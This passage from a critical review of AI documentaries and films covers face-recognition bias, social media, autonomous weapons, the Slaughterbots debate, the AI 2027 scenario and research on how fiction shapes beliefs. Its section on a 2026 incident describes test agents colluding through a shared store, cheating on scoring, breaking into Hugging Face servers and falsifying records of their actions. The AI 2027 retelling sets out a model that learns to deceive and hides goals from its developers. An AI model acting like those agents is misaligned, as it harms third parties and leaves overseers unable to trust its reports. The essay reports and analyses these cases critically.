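Lough's film shows what a director loses without access to Altman, since the bot can imitate his manner but can't reveal what OpenAI plans to do. Roher was far too gentle with the real Altman, but got Altman to describe his safety plan on camera in a few plain sentences that MIRI could then quote and criticize.

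## Documentaries built on harm that has already happened

Lough needed Altman, or at least a copy of him, because he wanted to know what OpenAI was planning. A director who starts from harm already done doesn't need the company's help, because there are victims to interview and often test results or court papers to check. Most directors of these films pick a documented case, show whom it hurt or what it broke, and then argue that the system behind it will do the same to other people.

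The last step is much harder than the others. One victim proves that a harm can happen, but showing that it happens often requires counting cases, and showing that the system caused it requires comparing outcomes with and without the system. Few film-makers can do either, so the strength of their argument usually depends on the quality of other people's research.

### A face the software couldn't find

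*Coded Bias* (2020), by the American director Shalini Kantayya, draws on very good research by Joy Buolamwini. Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was working on an art project that had to track her face. The software didn't detect it until she put on a white mask. Bad lighting might have caused a single failure, so she then tested commercial products systematically.

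*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' software for labeling faces as male or female. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, grouped by sex and skin tone. Buolamwini repeated the test with Inioluwa Deborah Raji in 2018. Gebru later appeared as one of the critics in *The AI Doc*.

| Company | Errors on all faces, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
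|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The average error of 6% to 12% hides a large gap between groups, because products that almost never failed on one group failed on up to a third of another. The comparison is fair because each program judged every face.

Microsoft had largely repaired the fault before the film's premiere, so its old error rate is a poor guide to its later product. But the second test also covered two companies that the first had left out, and the software from one of them, Amazon, was wrong about 31% of the darker-skinned women. Companies had apparently fixed the faults that outsiders measured, which supports Kantayya's larger argument, that firms sell such software without checking whom it fails, better than any single error rate does.

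Amazon correctly objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from identifying them, which is what the police want to do. Viewers of the film could easily miss this distinction. But the American standards institute NIST tested 189 face-matching programs in 2019 and found that many of them wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some of the best programs showed hardly any difference.

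Kantayya also shows London police stopping a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform after a false match, and Brooklyn tenants fighting their landlord's plan to put face recognition on the doors. The film treats both as one complaint, but the boy was misidentified, whereas the tenants would object even if the software recognised everyone perfectly. Better training photographs would help the boy but make the tenants' problem worse, so only the tenants need a ban.

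In January 2020, the month the film premiered, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a false facial recognition match. It was the first wrongful arrest of this kind to become public in the United States, and it was what the people in the film had feared.

### Three men in a control room

*The Social Dilemma* (2020), by Jeff Orlowski, is about the software that selects what people see on social media. Tristan Harris and other former employees of companies such as Google and Facebook explain how it learns to hold users' attention. Orlowski shows the damage through a fictional family. The teenage son, Ben, can't put his phone down, drifts into a fictional extremist movement and is arrested at a rally. Vincent Kartheiser plays the software as three men in a control room. When Ben tries to give up his phone for a week, they lure him back with news about his ex-girlfriend.

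The scenes explain the business model quickly, but Ben is an invented victim, so they aren't evidence of harm. Portraying the software as three men also misleads viewers, because a program that ranks posts by the chance of a click doesn't need to understand Ben or enjoy manipulating him. Like a screenwriter, Orlowski used actors to represent a danger that has no physical form.

The real evidence in the film is weaker than it looks. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt reports that hospital admissions for self-harm rose by 62% among older teenage girls in America and by 189% among younger ones after about 2010, when social media spread. Those increases are alarming, but their timing doesn't prove that social media caused them. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents in 2019, found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences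 in their well-being. An average effect that small can still hide serious harm to a minority, so the question remains open, but the film treats it as settled.

Facebook accused Orlowski of sensationalism and said it had already changed its news feed in a way that cut use by 50 million hours a day. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. Other critics disliked the choice of speakers. Documentary magazine later put "a former tech giant who now regrets everything" at the top of a list of warning signs in films about AI. Former insiders know how a product works, but a film built around them gives less room to people who criticised the industry without having worked in it.

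### Weapons without a victim

Jesse Sweet had hardly any documented harm to draw on when he made *Unknown: Killer Robots* (2023) for Netflix. The closest thing to a documented case came from Libya, where a United Nations panel reported that drones used in 2020 could attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that anyone had died that way. In place of real cases, Sweet used demonstrations, whereas *Slaughterbots* had used actors.

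A small drone explores a building by itself, and an AI pilot beats a human pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The most disturbing demonstration comes from chemists who normally use AI to find harmless medicines. They made a trivial change to their program so that it rewarded toxicity, and in less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The chemists synthesized none of them, and turning a list of molecules into a weapon would still take much more work.

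In *Unknown: Killer Robots*, the former soldier Paul Scharre describes a girl of about five or six who was scouting for the Taliban in Afghanistan. His team never considered shooting her, but he thinks a robot that followed the laws of war exactly would have shot her, because those laws set no minimum age for a combatant. This is the film's best argument, and it depends on a harm that didn't happen. The film makes a good case that autonomous weapons are possible, but a much weaker one about how they would behave in a war.

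### From eugenics to a Nazi chatbot

Valerie Veatch started *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) after she and other artists tried out Sora, OpenAI's video generator. According to Muldowney and Bender, the racist and sexist results and OpenAI's lack of interest in them horrified her. She read about the history of the field and interviewed about three dozen people. Bui points out in *Could AI Make This Documentary?* that most of them are philosophers, historians and cultural critics, while *The AI Doc* relies on technologists.

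The film opens with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that soon began praising Hitler. Veatch then goes back to the 19th century. Francis Galton, who devised the idea of statistical correlation, also coined the word "eugenics" for breeding better people. His follower Karl Pearson, another founder of modern statistics, held a professorship in eugenics. Because machine learning is applied statistics, Veatch sees its prejudices as inherited from the founders of that field.

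That is a broad conclusion to draw from one chatbot. Tay posted Nazi slogans largely because users fed them to it, and it would have done so whatever Pearson believed. People can also use a statistical method for purposes its inventors did not share. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, exposed racial bias with statistics, by comparing error rates.

The history is more convincing where an old assumption has survived along with the mathematics. Galton layered photographs of convicts, hoping to find the criminal face. More than a century later, companies sold software that judged job applicants partly by their facial expressions. People who know about Galton will be quicker to ask whether a face contains that information at all, a question that improving the software's accuracy can't settle.

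Bui also notes that the film's opening quotation, about a "time of monsters", is probably misattributed to the Italian philosopher Antonio Gramsci. The mistake is small, but awkward in a film about machines that repeat what they find.

One review of *Ghost in the Machine* was headlined "Already Behind the Times". Muldowney and Bender answer that history remains relevant when the industry changes its marketing, and that critics who complain about missing the latest buzzwords are trying to stay inside the story that companies tell. Bender appears in the film, so she has a stake in defending it. She is right about the history, and the film also covers the badly paid labour and environmental damage behind AI, which continue. But she and Muldowney don't address what the systems can do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face six months after the premiere were also applied statistics, and the history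 of eugenics would not have led a viewer to expect them.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Netflix's *Instadocs: AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute film released on 12 October 2026, covers the OpenAI incident of July 2026. It is the first of these films about harm that AI agents did by acting on their own. In the earlier films, the harm came from what people built, sold or did with software.

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on 898 tasks, each of which required breaking into test software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible by mistake.

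Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them left a request for help in a shared store of software, where others found it. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden answers, but they acted as if the scoring program would also check how they got them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. This effort was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the extra check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

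OpenAI was slow to understand what was going on. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know what that meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a separate investigation. It sent Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra (one of the pessimists in *The AI Doc*) and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR took no payment but accepted free access to AI models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. METR also admits that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.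 The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The incident received far more outside scrutiny than most company accidents do, but less than a public inquiry would provide.

The film bases its account of the agents' behaviour on METR's report and adds interviews with Greenblatt, Hugging Face's chief executive Clément Delangue, two technology journalists and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project. METR had agreed not to examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to change, so viewers of a film that follows METR's report closely will learn much more about the agents than about the company.

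### Giving the agents a voice

The film-makers used AI-generated voices for the agents' words. The showrunner, Steve Yaccino, gives his reasons in an article by Pozirekides (2026), *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*. He says the agents had different assignments and disagreed with one another, so they were not a "monolith". They also used exclamation marks and words of awe, which seemed to him "a deliberate communication choice by the AI".

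Much of this is documented. METR quotes an agent that found the others' messages and wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI describes one group of agents complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause. In another exchange, an agent noted that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to a real company and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Separate voices suit this material well. Viewers who know HAL or Skynet expect one central mind, so a crowd of programs that argue and pressure each other would be new to them.

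The emotion is harder to defend. The excited lines in OpenAI's timeline come from notes a model writes for itself while working through a problem. They weren't addressed to anybody, so Yaccino can hardly be right that they were a choice about communication. Many of the messages that agents did send look more like computer code, with long strings of capitals and underscores. OpenAI also allowed METR to publish only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and METR paraphrased others. On its page, Netflix answers "Yes" to the question of whether the film's conversations are real and then explains that the voices came from AI, but "Partly" would have been more accurate.

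A model trained on human writing may well produce "OH MY GOD" where a person would, but the words don't show that it feels anything. That is much harder to keep in mind when listening to a voice that sounds amazed than when reading the words.

Delangue was very disappointed. He complained on X that the film humanised the agents and aimed to frighten viewers, although he had spent more than two hours explaining to the film-makers that agents are technological systems, not aliens. According to the Turkish report *Hugging Face CEO'su, Netflix'i yapay zeka belgeselinde felaket gibi göstermekle suçladı*, he called the result a fun science-fiction film. Netflix had not replied when the report was published. HWSW's *A Hugging Face CEO-ja utálja a Hugging Face incidensről szóló Netflix dokut* (2026) agrees with him that the film's recurring, frightening robot voices present the programs as beings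 with human feelings.

A Romanian reviewer had the opposite impression. Playtech's *REVIEW „AI Gone Wild”, documentarul de pe Netflix* praises the film for making clear that these are systems that pursue a task by means nobody expected, not robots that suddenly become conscious and want to rule the world. So at least one viewer got the researchers' point despite the voices. The film probably does a good job of explaining how the agents worked together but a bad job of explaining what a single agent is. Yaccino could have kept the arguments and dropped the awe by showing the messages on screen, in their original odd spelling, while a neutral voice read them.

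Nobody can accuse him of faking a person, because the agents had no voice to imitate. POV Magazine's *What place does artificial intelligence have in documentaries* recalls the outrage over *Roadrunner* (2021), which used AI to imitate the voice of the dead chef Anthony Bourdain.

### Careless company or uncontrolled agents?

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *بين الحقيقة والإثارة... وثائقي «نتفليكس» يضع الذكاء الاصطناعي تحت المجهر*, Delangue also complained that the film leaves out OpenAI's poor containment and monitoring of its agents. He said it also omits the trouble his own team had when a commercial AI model was no help against the attack and they had to switch to an open one. The first omission is a serious gap, since it concerns the cause of the attack. The second matters to him commercially, because his company's business is open models.

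Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the incident. She says talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it makes the company look less guilty and its products more powerful. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that a company can avoid saying "we messed up with our experiment" by saying its model "went rogue". The title *AI Gone Wild* also shifts blame from OpenAI to the AI.

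The dispute affects what the case shows about AI systems at other companies. If the cause was poor containment, OpenAI can fix it and the case says little about other companies, but if the cause lies in how the models pursue a task, the problem will turn up elsewhere. OpenAI found evidence of both. Its staff missed the warning in May, but they also found that attempts to probe the test environment and contact other agents had become more common during the training of one model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* concludes that a lab can be responsible for its models without having them fully under control. That seems right. Khlaaf may well be correct that better engineering would have stopped these agents, but they got through partly by finding unknown security flaws, and stronger models will presumably find more.

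Delangue doesn't deny that the agent acted autonomously. In July he called the break-in the first "autonomous agent cyberattack", Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. He objects to the film's suggestion of a human mind, which an agent doesn't need in order to act without instructions.

### From July 2026 to the future

Both Netflix and OpenAI call the incident a warning shot. This one documented example shows that agents can join forces without permission and attack another company, an idea that sceptics could previously dismiss as speculation.

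It is much weaker evidence of how often they will. The 1,200 agents that used the message board were 6% of the total if OpenAI started 20,000, and 2.4% if it started 50,000. A film about the 700 attackers gives viewers no sense of the thousands of agents that never took part. The agents that used the board also weren't typical, since the 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed there. Agents with ordinary work and the usual safeguards might do this far less often.

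Getting from this break-in to human extinction requires further assumptions, such as that later systems will have aims they protect against people and that defences won't keep up. These agents were pursuing a test score, and the attack wound down when many of their runs ended. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which does bear directly on loss of control. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. This is a concern for anyone who relies on such records to catch a misaligned system, regardless of their views on extinction.

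A film that starts from past harm will always favour dangers that leave witnesses to interview, such as wrongful arrests. Extinction would leave none, so the lack of a documented case is very weak evidence that it is unlikely. Near misses are the best substitute, provided outsiders can study them properly. In July, Delangue asked OpenAI to release the complete traces of what its agents did, which would let other researchers check how typical the behaviour was. OpenAI had not agreed when Jacobs wrote about the request.

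## Staged warnings and online explainers

The makers of staged warnings and explainers usually control both the money and the final cut, so nobody makes them include the other side.

### Drones that recognise faces

*Slaughterbots* (2017) lasts just under eight minutes and opens with a staged product launch. The head of an invented arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. It flies at a mannequin and blows its skull open. He promises that $25 million will buy enough drones to kill half a city. In the unclaimed attacks that follow, drones kill a selected group of senators in the US Capitol and thousands of students at a dozen universities, CNN (2017) reported. Some drones blast holes in walls so that others can fly in and hunt for particular people. At the end Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, appears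 as himself to warn that the technology already exists and call for a ban.

The drones in *Slaughterbots* always obey their owners and kill the people their owners want dead, so the film is about misuse rather than misalignment. Russell thinks the Terminator makes people worry about the wrong thing, and he won't give an interview until the journalist promises not to illustrate it with one. Fortson found this a little ironic from the man behind *Slaughterbots*, but the film warns about a different danger.

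Russell told Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that he had campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2013 with articles, talks, an open letter and a visit to the White House. His main point was that one person could launch millions of them. In 2016, a senior American defence official seriously assured him that there was no risk of accidentally creating Skynet. Russell had just seen a short film about video game addiction and decided that he needed something like it.

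Russell wrote a one-page outline, and the production company Space Digital in Manchester replaced most of it. The sales pitch was entirely the company's idea, he said in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Future of Life Institute paid for the production once they had roughly agreed on a script. Every drone in the film is computer-generated, including the one in the salesman's hand.

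On 13 November 2017 Russell showed the film in Geneva, at a campaigners' event during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, says the film played a central part in press coverage of the talks, which ended with an agreement to continue. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. He takes that as a sign of how far the technology had come, but it also means that even experts can mistake a staged warning for reality.

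### Chicken wire and the Blitz

Paul Scharre, the former soldier who later appeared in *Unknown: Killer Robots*, works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that *Slaughterbots* "works great" as propaganda but fails miserably as an argument for a ban.

Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions that Scharre found in the film, all of which the plot depends on: governments mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody has an effective defence, governments can't keep the drones away from terrorists, and terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought they ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". The American government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down or ensnare small drones, and he thought chicken wire would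 stop the ones in the film. He accepted that the basic technology existed and that nobody could prevent terrorists from building crude versions, but he saw this as a reason to doubt a ban, which wouldn't stop them either. He also wasn't sure that a ban would cover the film's drones, because they pick out their victims fairly precisely.

Russell and three colleagues replied in January 2018, and the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their reply at length. They argue mainly that a few people can launch as many drones as they can buy if the drones need no pilot, whereas an attack with thousands of tanks or aircraft takes a state. They mention the Switchblade, a small armed drone already in mass production, and a 2016 test in which three American fighter jets released 103 tiny drones that flew as a swarm. The Switchblade needed a radio link and the swarm carried no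 weapons, so neither was a slaughterbot, but they expect an arms race to combine the two and make them cheaper. They put the 2015 budget of the terrorist group ISIS at $2 billion, probably enough to buy millions of such weapons if they were on the black market. Whether they would be available there is one of the things Scharre disputed.

On defences, the reply recalls the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. After nine months and 40,000 bomber flights, British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, which was worse than at the start. The comparison is good evidence that a country in urgent need of a defence can fail to find one quickly. But the figure presumably counts only bombers shot down, which would leave out shelters and the blackout, defences that protected people without destroying aircraft. Chicken wire is the same kind of defence, and it would protect people inside a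 lecture hall quite well, though not a student walking there.

Russell's answer about terrorists is stronger. He told Crowder that anybody who builds a few dozen drones may as well pilot them, so autonomy matters only for attacks with thousands. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, yet the treaty against them has kept large quantities off the market. A ban on autonomous weapons would likewise target factories, so Scharre's home-made drones are not an argument against it. Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than 50%.

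Events since then have not fully supported either side. According to Choussat (2026), people still pilot most small drones in war, and AI takes over only for the last part of the attack, because machines have trouble telling friend from enemy and coping with decoys. But Ukraine was making several million drones a year by 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Most are not palm-sized killers, but doubts about mass production look weaker than in 2017. These battlefield problems would also give students little protection, because a killer who doesn't care about mistakes can use an unreliable drone. Russell thought that a drone that worked half the time would be good enough.

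### The villain in *Writing Doom*

In Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024), the writers of a television series are told that the villain of their next season must be a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. A newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning joins them, and they argue about how and why such a machine would be dangerous. The film won the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* competition (2024), and one judge praised the way it adapts the paperclip example to a game of chess.

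This cleverly avoids the difficulties that push feature films towards vengeful robots. The drama is between the writers, so the machine needs no body, and a character who asks for a motive lets the expert explain why the AI may not need a hateful one. Colleagues can also raise the objections a viewer might have. The weakness is that Shepherd writes both sides. A real sceptic might have an answer she never thought of, and viewers who watch the fictional sceptics concede can easily think they have seen a fair debate.

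In Suzy Shepherd's later film *Seat at the Table*, a girl visits her father's AI company and imagines its flagship system as a polite, very bright boy. When the film was released, Shepherd wrote that AI stories, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". She doesn't care much for cheerful visions of the future either, and wants her next project to make preventing disaster look exciting.

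### How a forecast became a story

*AI 2027* is a written scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. It goes month by month from unreliable AI assistants to machines that can take over the world. *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025) retells it in a 35-minute video. It was the first long video from AI in Context, a YouTube channel that 80,000 Hours had just started. The presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor.

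Floyd uses blocks to show how much computing power each model needs, and soon runs out of blocks. An invented company, OpenBrain, stands in for the leading AI developers. Its model Agent-1 speeds up AI research by half in 2026. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 excellent programmers at 30 times human speed. With Agent-4, a year of progress takes a week. The company's safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of ten has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Floyd asks viewers to pause the video and decide for themselves.

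The best part explains how the machine goes wrong. In the text that 80,000 Hours played on its podcast, Agent-2 is mostly loyal but flatters people. Agent-3 has learned to deceive them because training rewarded deception, though it doesn't see them as enemies. Agent-4 understands that its aims differ from theirs and hides this. Nobody gave it a bad order, and it doesn't suddenly become angry. Floyd adds that it can "want" things without being conscious. He thinks Volkswagen wants less regulation, for example, though he doesn't think it is alive. Nothing in *Colossus* or *I, Robot* is as close to what researchers fear about training.

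The video conveys uncertainty less well. Floyd often reminds viewers that they are in a scenario, and he interrupts it with a "real world note". But in the note about Agent-3, he says this apparently far-fetched part is among the best grounded, because existing systems already cheat and hide it. That is useful evidence, and it makes the story more convincing. The two endings diverge only when the committee votes, so they convey uncertainty about what people will choose but hardly any about whether the technology will arrive on time. Floyd also introduces Kokotajlo as someone known for being "very early and very right" about AI.

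Critics complained that viewers never learned how much of the forecast rests on guesses. Kokotajlo is open about the guesswork in the interview. To estimate how fast a superintelligence could build an army of robots, his team multiplied the speed at which American industry converted to war production in the 1940s by about five. They chose that number by guessing that Elon Musk builds things twice as fast as other leading industrialists and that a superintelligence would be at least twice as fast as Musk. The critics also pointed to a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AI that matches people's general abilities. Those opinions count for less since the advances of 2026, but viewers in July 2025 should have heard them.

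A story with many steps is also less likely than it feels. If it has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening (0.8^10). But the danger doesn't depend on every step. Agent-4 could be just as hostile if the Chinese spies had failed, so one wrong detail shouldn't reassure anybody. Floyd supports the rest of the story by pointing out that AI companies released their first agents on schedule, but one correct detail shouldn't convince anybody of the rest.

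### *AI 2027* at the end of 2026

Most of the plot can't be checked yet, because its dramatic events begin in January 2027. In that month, OpenBrain's safety team worries that Agent-2 could hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. This partly happened about half a year early, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Some agents falsified records of their actions, but they didn't set up independent copies of themselves.

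The scenario has been less accurate about how people behave. In it, OpenBrain's executives resist a freeze because China is two months behind, and the public learns of the danger from a leak. After the real break-in, OpenAI paused some training and let outsiders investigate, and company heads soon asked for a slower pace. Kokotajlo's team has moved in a similar direction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain that its newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal, not a prediction, and includes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development.

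### Explainers without a plot

Older channels rely more on arguments than on dates. Robert Miles became known through the computing channel Computerphile, where he explained why a robot might resist anyone who reaches for its stop button. On his own channel, he mostly talks to the camera, explaining research on topics such as instrumental goals. Rational Animations makes cartoons, many narrated by Miles, including adaptations of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In one, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and the machine does so by blowing up the building.

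These videos age well because they contain no forecast that can fail, but they also give viewers no idea whether the danger is two years away or fifty. The team behind AI in Context chose a story partly because it thought an abstract case for existential risk would need more trust from strangers. One reader reasonably had the opposite intuition, since viewers can check the logic of the stop-button argument themselves but have to take Kokotajlo's word for March 2027. For its second long video, the channel covered a past incident in which Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

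### Who pays for the warnings

The Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to restrict both autonomous weapons and superintelligence, paid for *Slaughterbots* and gave *Writing Doom* a $20,000 prize. Both sums were small compared with the institute's assets, which were about $666 million in 2021. The prize came from a competition whose brief stated that humanity "should expect to lose control by default" if it builds machines more capable than people in every way. Shepherd was free to choose her story, but a film that portrayed superintelligence as harmless would have had little chance of winning.

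80,000 Hours spent roughly $160,000 on the *AI 2027* video, including staff time. The organization's largest donor has long been Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy has also paid for videos by Rational Animations, so viewers of both channels may think that two independent sources agree when the two share a funder.

These groups are open about what they want. Cussins (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, announced *Slaughterbots* on the institute's website as a "fictitious video" by researchers and campaigners. In Chana and Floyd's *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the makers explain that the channel is about the risks of AI and what people can do about them, and 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) calls for the wider public to join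 the debate. But people who come across a video on YouTube don't usually read the announcement first. The name AI in Context sounds like a news programme, and in *Slaughterbots* Russell introduces himself only after the massacre. It would be easy to add a line at the beginning about who paid and what they want.

Much more money is available for the opposite message. In March, Fortune (2026) reported a $3.5 million prize for optimistic science fiction, backed by Google and launched by Peter Diamandis, one of the optimists in *The AI Doc*. Five finalists receive $100,000 each for a trailer or short film, and the winner gets $2.5 million to turn it into a feature. The $3.5 million total is 50 times the $70,000 that the Future of Life Institute awarded in its whole competition. Google sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in hopeful films. The institute has no such interest in frightening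 ones, although a campaign group does need people to stay worried if it wants their support.

A film's funding gives viewers a fair idea of what it may leave out, though it doesn't make the film wrong. *Slaughterbots*, for example, may not show defences that work, and a film made for Google's prize may not show a company losing control of its product.

### Scaremongering or the only way to show it?

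Scharre called *Slaughterbots* "propaganda", and the word fits because the film shows a worst case, makes it look real and follows it with an appeal for support. Russell's defence is that he tried everything else first. After three years of articles and slides, a senior official was still thinking about Skynet. There was also no real attack to film, and if campaigners had to wait for one, the warning would come too late for its victims.

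There are good reasons to stage a danger, but films can also show real demonstrations, as *Unknown: Killer Robots* did, and laboratories can test parts of a scenario. In 2018 a Swiss government centre set off a three-gram charge against a model head and concluded that a person would be very unlikely to survive. The test showed that the small charges carried by the drones in *Slaughterbots* could be lethal. Neither the test nor the film could show how likely such an attack is, or whether anyone would build millions of the drones, though the film could show what an attack would look like.

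The charge of scaremongering is fairest when a film hides a disputed assumption. The salesman in *Slaughterbots* boasts that nothing can stop his drones. When Crowder asked whether this was true, Russell answered that "of course, he would say that", and added that he knew of no effective defence but that some of the work was secret. The film includes nothing as careful as that answer. It could have shown an engineer in the audience asking the salesman about nets and jamming, and it would still have been frightening.

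## What fiction does to viewers' beliefs about AI

Fiction reaches far more people than the staged warnings campaigners make to change people's minds, although the studios behind *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* mainly wanted to sell tickets. In February 2016, CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) asked 1,021 American adults to choose the best of seven films about AI. *I, Robot* came first with 27%, ahead of *The Terminator* with 18%. Only 19% had seen none of the seven, according to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries. The study also cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media.

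All this viewing hadn't caused much panic. In the CBS poll, 30% thought AI was a greater threat to humanity than human intelligence, while about two thirds thought human intelligence was the greater threat. When asked about putting an off button on every device with AI, 68% liked the idea and 15% thought it was pointless because the devices would turn themselves back on. The poll was partly a joke (it also asked where people would hide from a robot army), so its answers about danger deserve less weight than its answers about films.

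Such wide exposure makes it hard to study how the films affect beliefs. Ideally, researchers would compare people who have seen them with similar people who haven't, but the second group is small.

### Four routes from screen to belief

Cultivation is the slowest of the four routes that researchers have proposed. The theory predicts that over thousands of hours of viewing, people gradually come to see the world as it most often appears on screen, and that the effect grows with the amount they watch. It originally dealt with television as a whole, but *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that a single genre can have a stronger effect. It isn't obvious which portrayal of AI is most common, but most servant robots on screen are loyal, so a heavy viewer might well learn to trust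 robots.

Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, can change viewers' beliefs in a single evening. Absorbed viewers argue with the story less, so they may leave the cinema closer to its view. The effect should be strongest in the most absorbed viewers, and its direction should depend on the film.

A brief mention of the Terminator just before a question about military drones may colour people's answers, because the film is fresh in their minds. This priming doesn't require their underlying beliefs to change, so the effect should soon wear off.

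A film can also give people a plot and characters to borrow when describing something they have never seen. This idea draws on the sociologist William Gamson, who treated media as material people use in conversation rather than as something that determines what they think. On this view, people will talk about AI in terms of films, even films they don't believe, and will struggle to describe futures that films rarely show.

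| Route | Time needed | Who should be affected most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivation | Years | People who watch the most | Heavy and light viewers of similar background believe the same things |
| Transportation | One film | The most absorbed viewers | Absorbed viewers change no more than bored ones |
| Priming | Minutes | People who have just had a reminder | The order of the questions makes no difference |
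| Templates | Years, often second-hand | Anyone who knows the plots, even without having seen the films | People describe good and bad futures equally well |

### People who watch a lot of science fiction

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. People who had seen more of the films tended to feel warmer about robots. The correlation was 0.28, so the number of films seen accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes (0.28²). Three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, were also weakly linked to warmer attitudes on their own. *The Terminator*, *2001* and the other films with threatening machines had no detectable link with attitudes.

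The sample was unusual. Nearly half of it came from a London event in 2010, where people in costume had bought tickets for a film without knowing it would be *Blade Runner*. They filled in the questionnaire before entering a room with a real robot. The rest answered online. Riek and colleagues admit that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology.

Brewer and colleagues had much better data. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again about six months later. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors* (2020) reports that in the first round, 67% of frequent science-fiction viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of those who watched none. But when Brewer and colleagues controlled for education, income, sex, trust in scientists and other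 traits, and used a slightly broader measure of support for AI, they no longer found a link with science-fiction viewing. Viewing also didn't predict whether people's support rose or fell by the autumn. The total time people spent watching television made no difference either, so the results as a whole count against cultivation.

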